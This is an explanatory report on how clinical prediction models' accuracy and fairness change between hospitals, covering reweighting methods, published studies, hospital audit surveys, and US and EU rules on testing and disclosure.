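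Testers need some outcomes to find out whether a shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the model on the examples that a classifier, trained to tell the original data from the new data, most confidently labels as new. In their experiments, this required outcome labels for 0.1% to 1% of the sample. A hospital could likewise review the records of the patients most unlike those in the training data. But if 5% of these patients have the outcome, a review of 50 would include only two or three who do, too few to measure the model's sensitivity.

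### Reweighting the first hospital's results

When testers know how two hospitals differ, they can calculate the expected performance at the second if nothing else differs. In the running example, half of the patients are under 65, sensitivity is 60% in the younger group and 80% in the older, and overall sensitivity is 76%. Suppose that 80% of a second hospital's patients are under 65. To estimate performance there, testers count each younger patient in the original test as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 patients and each older patient as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

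| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted patients with the outcome | 50 × 1.6 = 80 | 200 × 0.4 = 80 | 160 |
| Weighted cases that the model flags | 30 × 1.6 = 48 | 160 × 0.4 = 64 | 112 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% | 70% |

At the second hospital, overall sensitivity would drop from 76% to 70%, although the model works exactly as well as before in each age group. The same age-group weights would lower the false-positive rate from 18% to 11%.

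Suppose the second hospital tests the model and finds a sensitivity of 62%. The difference in age explains 6 of the 14 points lost, leaving 8 unexplained. If those 8 points are lost entirely among younger patients, their sensitivity is 44% and the gap between the age groups is 36 points. If they are lost entirely among older patients, their sensitivity is 64% and the gap is only 4 points. The second hospital therefore can't judge fairness from the overall figure and has to compute sensitivity separately for each group.

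Chance could also account for much of the shortfall. The expected 70% has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 5 for the original 76%, because half of its weight comes from 50 younger patients with the outcome. Even if the second hospital measured sensitivity without error, a difference of 8 points would only just be statistically significant.

Reweighting by age also doesn't adjust for other differences between the hospitals. The remaining 8 points could come from differences in how common illnesses are within each age group, in equipment, in treatment or in how staff record the outcome. Testers can weight by more characteristics, but some kinds of patient may then be so rare at the first hospital that the result depends on a handful of records.

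### Splitting a drop in performance into parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) deals with rare kinds of patient by comparing the hospitals on the kinds they have in common. It constructs a shared group *S* that weights each kind of patient in proportion to *pq*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are its shares at the first and second hospital. A kind that is rare at either hospital therefore gets little weight.

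In practice, testers get the weights from a membership model that uses only the predictors. If each hospital supplies the same number of patients, a patient at the first hospital gets a weight equal to the estimated probability of coming from the second, and the reverse. The change in average error then has three parts:

E_Q[*R*_Q] − E_P[*R*_P] = (E_S[*R*_P] − E_P[*R*_P]) + E_S[*R*_Q − *R*_P] + (E_Q[*R*_Q] − E_S[*R*_Q]).

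*P* and *Q* are the first and second hospitals, and *R*_P and *R*_Q are the model's average errors at those hospitals for patients with given characteristics. The first part is the effect of moving from the first hospital's patients to the shared group. The second is the change in error for similar patients. The third is the effect of moving from the shared group to the second hospital's patients.

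The running example illustrates the calculation. The error is a missed case, and the only characteristic is age group. Suppose sensitivity at the second hospital is 44% for younger patients and still 80% for older ones.

| Patients with the outcome | Share under 65 | Missed, at the first hospital's rates | Missed, at the second hospital's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 20% | 24.0% | 27.2% |
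| Shared group | 32% | 26.3% | 31.4% |
| Second hospital | 50% | 30.0% | 38.0% |

Missed cases rise from 24% to 38%. The shared-group calculation splits this rise into 2.3 points (24.0% to 26.3%), 5.1 points (26.3% to 31.4%) and 6.6 points (31.4% to 38.0%). Simple reweighting goes from 24% to 30% to 38%, attributing 6 points to age and 8 to changes within age groups. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the shared group has fewer younger patients than the second hospital, and only younger patients had worse results. Simple reweighting addresses the second hospital's question more directly, but the shared group gives steadier estimates when some of the second hospital's patients are rare at the first.

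Both methods report averages, which can hide a large decline in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the simpler split and searches for subgroups in which either part is large. If it finds one, it looks for the variables responsible. In the example, it should find the younger patients, whose missed cases rose by 16 points.

The remedy depends on which part is large. Cai and colleagues recommend reweighting the training data if the first part is large, and collecting data on patients unlike those in the training data if the third is. If the second part is large, the model may need new predictors or retraining on the second hospital's records.

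The researchers tested the method on census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia without information on education was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to the second part, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The third part was large for a model trained only on people aged 25 and under, and training on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data covered all ages but included too many young people, reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers knew which remedy to expect because they had created these shifts themselves. A hospital would be less certain of the cause.

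### A network that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed how a model's predictions can depend on differences between hospitals. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the others. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

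Separate networks identified the source of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Ranking those images for pneumonia by source alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, so a network could score well without detecting much disease. To test this explanation, the team varied the prevalence at the two training sites. With equal prevalence, the network performed consistently in Indiana. A tenfold difference improved its results at the training sites but not in Indiana.

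Pooling data from several hospitals therefore does not guarantee that a model will work at another. Removing the patterns that identify each hospital may not help either. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a network to find features that look alike in old and new satellite images. The method reduced the drop in performance caused by differences in the features, but the relation between features and outcomes became less stable, and accuracy on the new images did not improve.

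### Equal at Stanford, unequal among veterans

*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts which patients will still be getting opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. The team tested it on patients at Stanford, its original hospital, and then on 397,150 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. Finally, they retrained it on 80% of the veterans and tested it on the rest.

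| | Stanford | Veterans | Veterans, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Prolonged opioid use was much more common among the veterans (34.3%, compared with 14.7% at Stanford). At Stanford, the model performed equally across groups. Among veterans, its AUROC was 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for others. It was 0.63 for veterans who had taken opioids before surgery and 0.68 for those who had not. Retraining improved the model's performance for most groups, but the gap between patients with and without earlier opioid use remained.

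The contrast between the two sites is weaker than it looks. The Stanford test had 8,301 patients, of whom about 1,200 had the outcome, so the overall AUROC has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. For a group one-tenth that size, the margin would be about 5 points, so the 2-point gap for Hispanic patients could have existed at Stanford and gone undetected.

The team also reports that for patients with earlier opioid use, the threshold at which treating everybody has no net benefit rose from about 20% to about 50%, and takes this as a sign that the model is less useful for them. But that threshold always equals the prevalence of the outcome, so the rise mainly shows that prolonged use was more common in this group of veterans. The calibration curves are better evidence of a fault, because they show that the model underestimated these patients' risk wherever it predicted less than 60%.

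### Corrections that did not hold elsewhere

If performance gaps between demographic groups vary from hospital to hospital, a correction that closes them at one may fail at another. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, using skin images and health records. They found that settings often differed by several kinds of shift at once, while many methods for preserving fairness assume only one.

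Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested methods for correcting demographic bias on images of the chest, skin and eye, including six collections of chest X-rays. The methods reduced gaps between demographic groups on new patients from the original source. However, the models that were fairest on those patients were often not the fairest on images from other sources. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer on images from other sources.

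Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, examined four simpler corrections that give small racial and ethnic groups more influence in training. One gives these groups more weight, one repeats their records, and two generate artificial records in different ways. They trained models to predict death in hospital among patients with heart failure, using either 43,663 hospitalisations in Boston or 23,566 at Stanford from 2016 to 2019. They tested all the models on 37,008 Stanford hospitalisations from 2021 to 2024, which covers both a move to another hospital and a move to later years.

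None of the corrections consistently improved AUROC within groups, and some made it worse. One reason is that some groups had few real patients. The Boston data included 29,614 hospitalisations of White patients and 45 of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, about six of which ended in death. Making the groups equal by repetition means using each of the 45 records about 658 times.

Simulations helped explain the results. The corrections only added noise when the predictors had the same relation to the outcome in both groups, but three of the four improved AUROC for the smaller group when the relation differed.

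The sensitivity results are less useful because Kumar and Rose used much higher thresholds than a hospital would choose. They used either 50% or the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. Only about 5% of the patients died, so a model that flags nobody is about 95% accurate, and the uncorrected Stanford models had a sensitivity below 5% at the accuracy-based threshold. Some corrections raised sensitivity by up to 15 percentage points in some groups, but the gains depended on the type of model and the threshold, so the corrections might perform differently at the threshold a hospital would use.

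### What one hospital's result predicts

Equal performance at one hospital is weak evidence of equal performance at another, even when the model works the same way at both. In an earlier version of the running example, the model detected 82.5% of cases in patients with a long-term illness and 20% in others, regardless of age. Among younger patients, 10% had such an illness, and the model's sensitivity was 60%. If only 5% of younger patients have one at the next hospital, sensitivity in that group drops to 49%. The gap with older patients grows from 20 points to 31, with no change in the model or in anyone's risk.

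There are also theoretical reasons why results may not carry over. Only label shift guarantees equal error rates across groups for a model that ignores the group, and Pfohl and colleagues show that even this guarantee carries over from a selected sample to the full population only if selection does not depend on the group. In theory, calibration by group carries over more readily, but only if similar patients have similar risks in both populations, and the clot model's predictions were too high in one sample and too low in another.

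Testers cannot avoid this problem by estimating a model's performance before they have outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* simulated a change in the relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes, and every method it tested for predicting error at the second hospital became more biased as the change grew.

Finding a gap between patient groups at one hospital is more informative than finding none, because the next hospital then knows where to look. The gap may still differ in size there, since race gaps in the false-positive rates of chest X-ray models differed between Boston and Stanford. It can also change direction. The pattern of missed disease by age and sex partly reversed between the Boston and NIH data.

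### A study across many hospitals

Comparing two hospitals cannot show how much fairness varies between hospitals. With the case numbers in the running example, the gap in sensitivity has a standard error of 7.5 points, so two hospitals with the same true gap could report gaps 20 points apart by chance.

A better study would run one unchanged model silently at about 25 hospitals, define the outcome the same way at each, and measure calibration and error rates in the same subgroups. With nine times as many cases per hospital as in the example, each hospital's standard error would fall to 2.5 points. Researchers could then separate real variation between hospitals from chance and calculate a prediction interval for the gap at a new hospital. If the average gap were 20 points and true gaps typically differed from it by 5, the interval would run from about 10 to 30 points, so the gap at a new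 hospital would probably be in the same direction. If they typically differed by 15, the interval would run from about −12 to 52, and the other hospitals' results would be of little help in predicting the new hospital's gap.

The researchers could also leave out each hospital in turn, as de Winkel and colleagues did, and predict its gap in three ways: by assuming there is none, by using the average gap at the other hospitals, and by reweighting the other hospitals' results to match its patients. If reweighting predicted the gap accurately, a small hospital could rely largely on tests done elsewhere. Otherwise, each hospital would need outcomes from its own patients in every group that matters.

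Such studies are far from current practice. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* estimates that researchers externally validated only about 14% of clinical prediction models in 2025. In a sample of 90 publications, about a third of the quantities researchers set out to estimate were vaguely defined. Researchers running a multi-site study would have to state in advance whether they are testing transfer to other hospitals, later years or both. They should also include small and rural hospitals, since both centres in the heart-failure study were in or near cities.

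## Who must test and what rules require

Developers, hospitals and regulators could each do the testing, but each has limitations. Developers hold the training data and can fix the model, but they profit from sales and don't have the records of the patients a hospital will use it on. Hospitals have those records but often can't see how a vendor's model works. Regulators can demand results and compare many sites, but they review only the products the law assigns to them.

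Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, want every model tested where staff will use it. They accept that the cost of testing falls hardest on small rural hospitals and those serving poor patients, which are also the most exposed to a biased model. They therefore propose that vendors supply ready-made tools for local validation, governments fund shared infrastructure, and similar hospitals pool their data on rare conditions. They also question whether a hospital that cannot evaluate a model safely should use it at all. In the running example, however, a hospital that went without the model would lose the equivalent of 22 detected cases per 1,000 patients in each age group.

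A Medicare pilot called WISeR shows some of what a government can find when it checks vendors. In six US states, AI from six companies helps decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare's managers sent compliance demands to four of the six companies, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not. The software may have been meant to approve only clear cases and refer the rest, so these differences are not necessarily errors. The figures don't compare groups of patients, but without the government's records nobody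 outside the programme would know how often clinicians changed the software's answer.

### What hospitals report doing

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their technology every year. Since 2023, it has asked hospitals that use predictive models how many of those models they evaluate on their own patients. The table combines figures from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and a brief by ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software.

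| Share of hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked most or all models for accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checked most or all models for bias | 45.0% | 56.9% |
| Checked at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored most or all models after deployment | Not asked | 58.1% |

The share of hospitals that checked any model for bias hardly changed, so the rise came mainly from hospitals checking more of their models. In 2024, another 21% answered "don't know" to the question about bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts the share that checked most or all models at 52.9% in the same survey, probably because it also counts hospitals whose models run outside the record system. It reports that 46.7% of hospitals that used models did all three kinds of check on most or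 all of them, and 32.6% did none of the checks that widely.

These answers usually come from a hospital's chief information officer, and about half of hospitals did not respond. A hospital that compared two averages by sex and one that drew calibration curves for ten subgroups could both answer "yes". The results also don't show what hospitals did when they found a gap. The share of respondents unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year, and these hospitals would have trouble asking the developer what population a model was trained on.

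Healthcare Dive reports that in the 2023 survey, hospitals with high operating margins, members of health systems and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check for accuracy and bias. Bielick and colleagues found that rural hospitals, very small hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to do these checks. ONC found similar differences in 2024 by hospital size, location and health system membership.

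Independent hospitals and those in deprived areas are also less likely to have models to test. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in health systems used predictive models, compared with 37% of independent ones. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2025 survey and found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 percentage points less likely to use it than others, after adjustment for other characteristics. The study measured adoption but not bias checks, so the latest figures on testing are from 2024.

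### What one audit took

The best-documented local audit is Stanford's, reported in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022). The team tested two models, one built by Epic and one by Stanford, that identify patients who should discuss their wishes for end-of-life care. The outcome was clinicians' answers when asked whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a set period.

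| | Epic model | Stanford model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, general hospital wards | 20% | 69% |
| Sensitivity, cancer wards | 27% | 89% |
| Patients flagged, general hospital wards | 11% | 38% |
| Patients flagged, cancer wards | 21% | 75% |

Positive predictive value was at least 76% in every setting, so most patients flagged by either model had the outcome. Both models underestimated risk, and Epic's did so more severely. Performance did not differ by sex, but both models had lower sensitivity for Hispanic men whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other". The outcome was a clinician's opinion, so the evaluation would not have detected a bias shared by clinicians and model.

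The audit took 115 person-hours, or about three weeks of one person's work, spread over 8 to 10 months that were mostly spent waiting. People at Stanford most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as barriers to routine audits. All ten clinicians surveyed said that subgroup performance would affect their decision to use a model, although they might still keep using a tool they already have.

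An academic centre can spare 115 hours for one model, but a hospital with 20 models would need 2,300 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. If all 731 hospitals using version 2 of Epic's sepsis model each spent 115 hours on it, the total would be about 84,000 hours, or some 40 years of one person's work, much of it duplicated.

### What developers publish

Public documents rarely give a hospital enough information to skip its own testing. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, read the public summaries of 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised up to 2023. Of these summaries, 81.6% did not give the ages of the patients tested. Only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity, so at most 3.6% gave results by race. Companies may have given the FDA more information, but hospitals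 can't see it.

Research papers do somewhat better. Bozkurt, Cahan and colleagues (2020) reviewed 164 studies of models built on health records in *Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models using electronic health records*. They found that 64% of the studies did not report race or ethnicity, 24% did not report sex and 21% did not report age. Studies that did report these characteristics may still not have reported results by subgroup.

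### The US disclosure rule and its removal

From January 2025, vendors of certified health-record software had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, in a summary often called a model card. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The facts included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks and how the vendor would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that vendors had to state in plain language which demographic data the tool used, and let users open this information from the software. The card also had a place for measures of fairness, but ONC did not define fairness or require a particular result. Vendors also had a separate duty to manage the tools' risks.

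ONC's new rule, HTI-5, removes both duties. It appeared on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, so the duties remain in force until then. ONC kept this change but dropped many of the other cuts it had proposed. It had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

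Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation* notes that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the cards' main readers had always been the staff who buy, approve and monitor software, not clinicians on a shift.

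### The FDA and the rule against discrimination

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks developers for more detail on subgroups than the model card called for. It recommends that test data resemble the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race, ethnicity and disease severity, and that developers report performance for relevant subgroups as well as overall. FDA guidance describes what the agency wants to receive, but even final guidance does not bind developers.

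Many clinical prediction models never reach the FDA. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if it does not analyse medical images or signals and if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. In January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on this exemption, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Chest X-ray models remain devices because they analyse images, but Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside health records are outside FDA review. For those tools, the rule against discrimination will be the only federal minimum once HTI-5 takes effect.

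That rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies to hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding. It forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support patient care decisions. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. Mondaq's *Healthcare Regulatory Check-Up Newsletter* (2025) reports that courts have invalidated some rules issued under the same section of the law, but Nonalgorithmic still treated this one as in force in November 2026.

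The duty to search covers only models that use a listed characteristic as an input, but other models can also perform unequally across groups. A chest X-ray network has no input for race or age, so a hospital could complete its search without examining the network. The general ban would still apply, but the hospital would have less reason to look for a problem.

The removal of model cards also makes the duty harder to fulfil. The government said when it issued the rule that it would judge a hospital's efforts partly by its size and resources, and by what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination. A hospital that receives less information from developers can therefore do less and still comply.

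### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts most of the duty on developers. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device requiring outside assessment or if it triages emergency patients. Developers of these systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended patients and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must also suit the setting where the system will operate, which partly addresses the need for local validation. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe performance for specific groups. Hospitals must monitor the system in use.

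The Act may let developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they have no other effective way to detect and correct bias. A developer who is not allowed to record ethnicity cannot test for differences by ethnicity.

The original timetable applied these duties to triage software from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Under either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. A second proposal, from December 2025, would leave medical devices largely to the EU's existing device law.

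### Voluntary standards

Four voluntary standards address some of what the laws do not cover. Three are for researchers and developers, and the fourth is for hospitals.

| Standard | Purpose | What it asks about subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model | Report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups, and describe any steps taken to make the model fair |
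| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Questions for reviewers judging such a study | Judge whether the patients, predictors, outcome or analysis could make the results misleading, including for particular groups |
| STANDING Together (2025) | 29 recommendations on health datasets | Document who is in the data and who is missing, name the groups at risk in advance, and test the model on them |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (2025) | Guidance for hospitals | Ask vendors about known biases and whether they tested the model on similar patients, then monitor it locally |

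TRIPOD+AI covers only what researchers report, so a paper can follow it fully and still describe a model that fails in women. PROBAST+AI rates the study rather than the model, so a careful study of a biased model would get a good rating. STANDING Together comes closest to prescribing a subgroup test, because developers who follow it name the groups in advance and so can't report only those in which the model did well.

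The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary, but it could have the widest effect if it became a condition of accreditation, because the Commission accredits most US hospitals. The guidance relies on vendors to answer hospitals' questions, and federal rules will soon stop requiring vendors to prepare those answers.

### Why no rule sets a numerical limit

None of these laws or standards sets a limit on the gap between subgroups. Some lead to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the FDA authorises a device or whether a hospital discriminated, but officials judge each case separately. The vendor in the running example could publish the model's sensitivities of 60% and 80% and satisfy every disclosure requirement described here.

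A legislator who wanted to set a numerical limit would have to choose between the views of fairness set out earlier. A law that limited the gap in sensitivity between groups to 10 percentage points would ban the simulated model in the GUIDE study, even though that model gave every patient the correct risk. A limit on calibration errors would allow that model, but it would also allow the crude model that gives all patients their group's average risk. Either limit would be hard to apply to small groups.

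Regulators could avoid this choice by requiring developers to report specific results instead of setting a limit. These could include a calibration curve for each subgroup and the counts suggested earlier for pooled testing. A hospital could then calculate error rates or net benefit, whichever it preferred. The model card came close to this but let developers decide how to measure fairness.

### Whether binding rules are worth their cost

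The main argument for binding rules is that patients bear the harm from a flawed model but have no part in choosing it. A vendor gains little by publishing a weakness in its model if competitors don't disclose similar ones. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive models got some of them from the vendor of their record system. Record systems are difficult to replace, so a dissatisfied hospital has little power to demand changes.

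Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and ask for them again at each update. A large health system could do this, but an independent rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably no specialist to read the answers. It is also cheaper for a vendor to publish the facts once than for hundreds of hospitals to request them separately. This argument supports compulsory disclosure better than compulsory local testing, because each hospital would have to pay for its own tests.

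Opponents reply that rules are sure to create burdens, while their benefits are uncertain. Vendors pass on the cost of compliance, small companies may leave the market, and a hospital that must audit every model may use fewer of them. A broad rule may also cover low-risk tools, such as those that predict missed appointments. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

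The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate covers all 21 criteria that the rule removes or revises, so it does not show what the model cards cost. Clinicians' lack of interest in the cards is weak evidence that the cards were useless, because purchasing and safety staff may have read them. But supporters have not shown that the cards changed what hospitals bought or improved any patient's outcome.

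The survey also does not establish whether the rules led more hospitals to check for bias. Bias checks became more common between 2023 and 2024, but hospitals answered the 2024 survey between April and September, before vendors had to supply model cards and hospitals had to look for tools that might discriminate. The government had announced the model card requirement in 2023, so some hospitals may have been preparing for it. Others may have acted because of publicity about biased models, or because their record system made testing easier.

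### What would show that required testing helps patients

A requirement to test helps patients only if tests find faults, hospitals correct them, and the corrections improve care. Suppose one audit in five finds a fault that a hospital can correct, and half of the hospitals do so. Ten audits would then produce one correction. At Stanford's rate, this would take 1,150 person-hours, or about seven months of one person's work. That effort would be worthwhile if the correction led to earlier treatment for dozens of patients with sepsis, but hard to justify if it slightly improved a prediction that staff ignore. Nobody has measured these proportions, but hospitals could begin by publishing what each audit found and what they changed because of it.

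The most direct evidence would come from a trial that paid for audits at randomly chosen hospitals and compared those hospitals with others that carried on as usual. The trial would have to be very large. If one audit in ten led to a correction, and each correction raised sensitivity in the affected group from 60% to 70%, average sensitivity would rise by only 1 percentage point. Detecting this would take roughly 37,000 patients with the outcome from the affected groups in each arm, and even more because patients at the same hospital tend to be similar.

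A smaller trial could enrol only hospitals whose models have a known gap, and randomly choose which correct it first. Detecting a rise in sensitivity from 60% to 70% would take about 350 patients with the outcome in each arm, again before allowing for similarities between patients at the same hospital. The trial would measure the benefit of a correction, and the published audits would show how often a requirement to test leads to a correction. Because higher sensitivity does not help a patient whose nurse has already called the doctor, researchers would also need to record time to treatment, unnecessary treatment and deaths.

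Researchers could get cheaper but weaker evidence from the end of the model-card rule. The hospital association could repeat its question about bias checks in 2027 and compare hospitals that wrote the disclosures into their contracts with those that did not. Hospitals that negotiate such contracts probably differ in other ways, so researchers would need each hospital's earlier answers to see whether its testing changed after December 2026.
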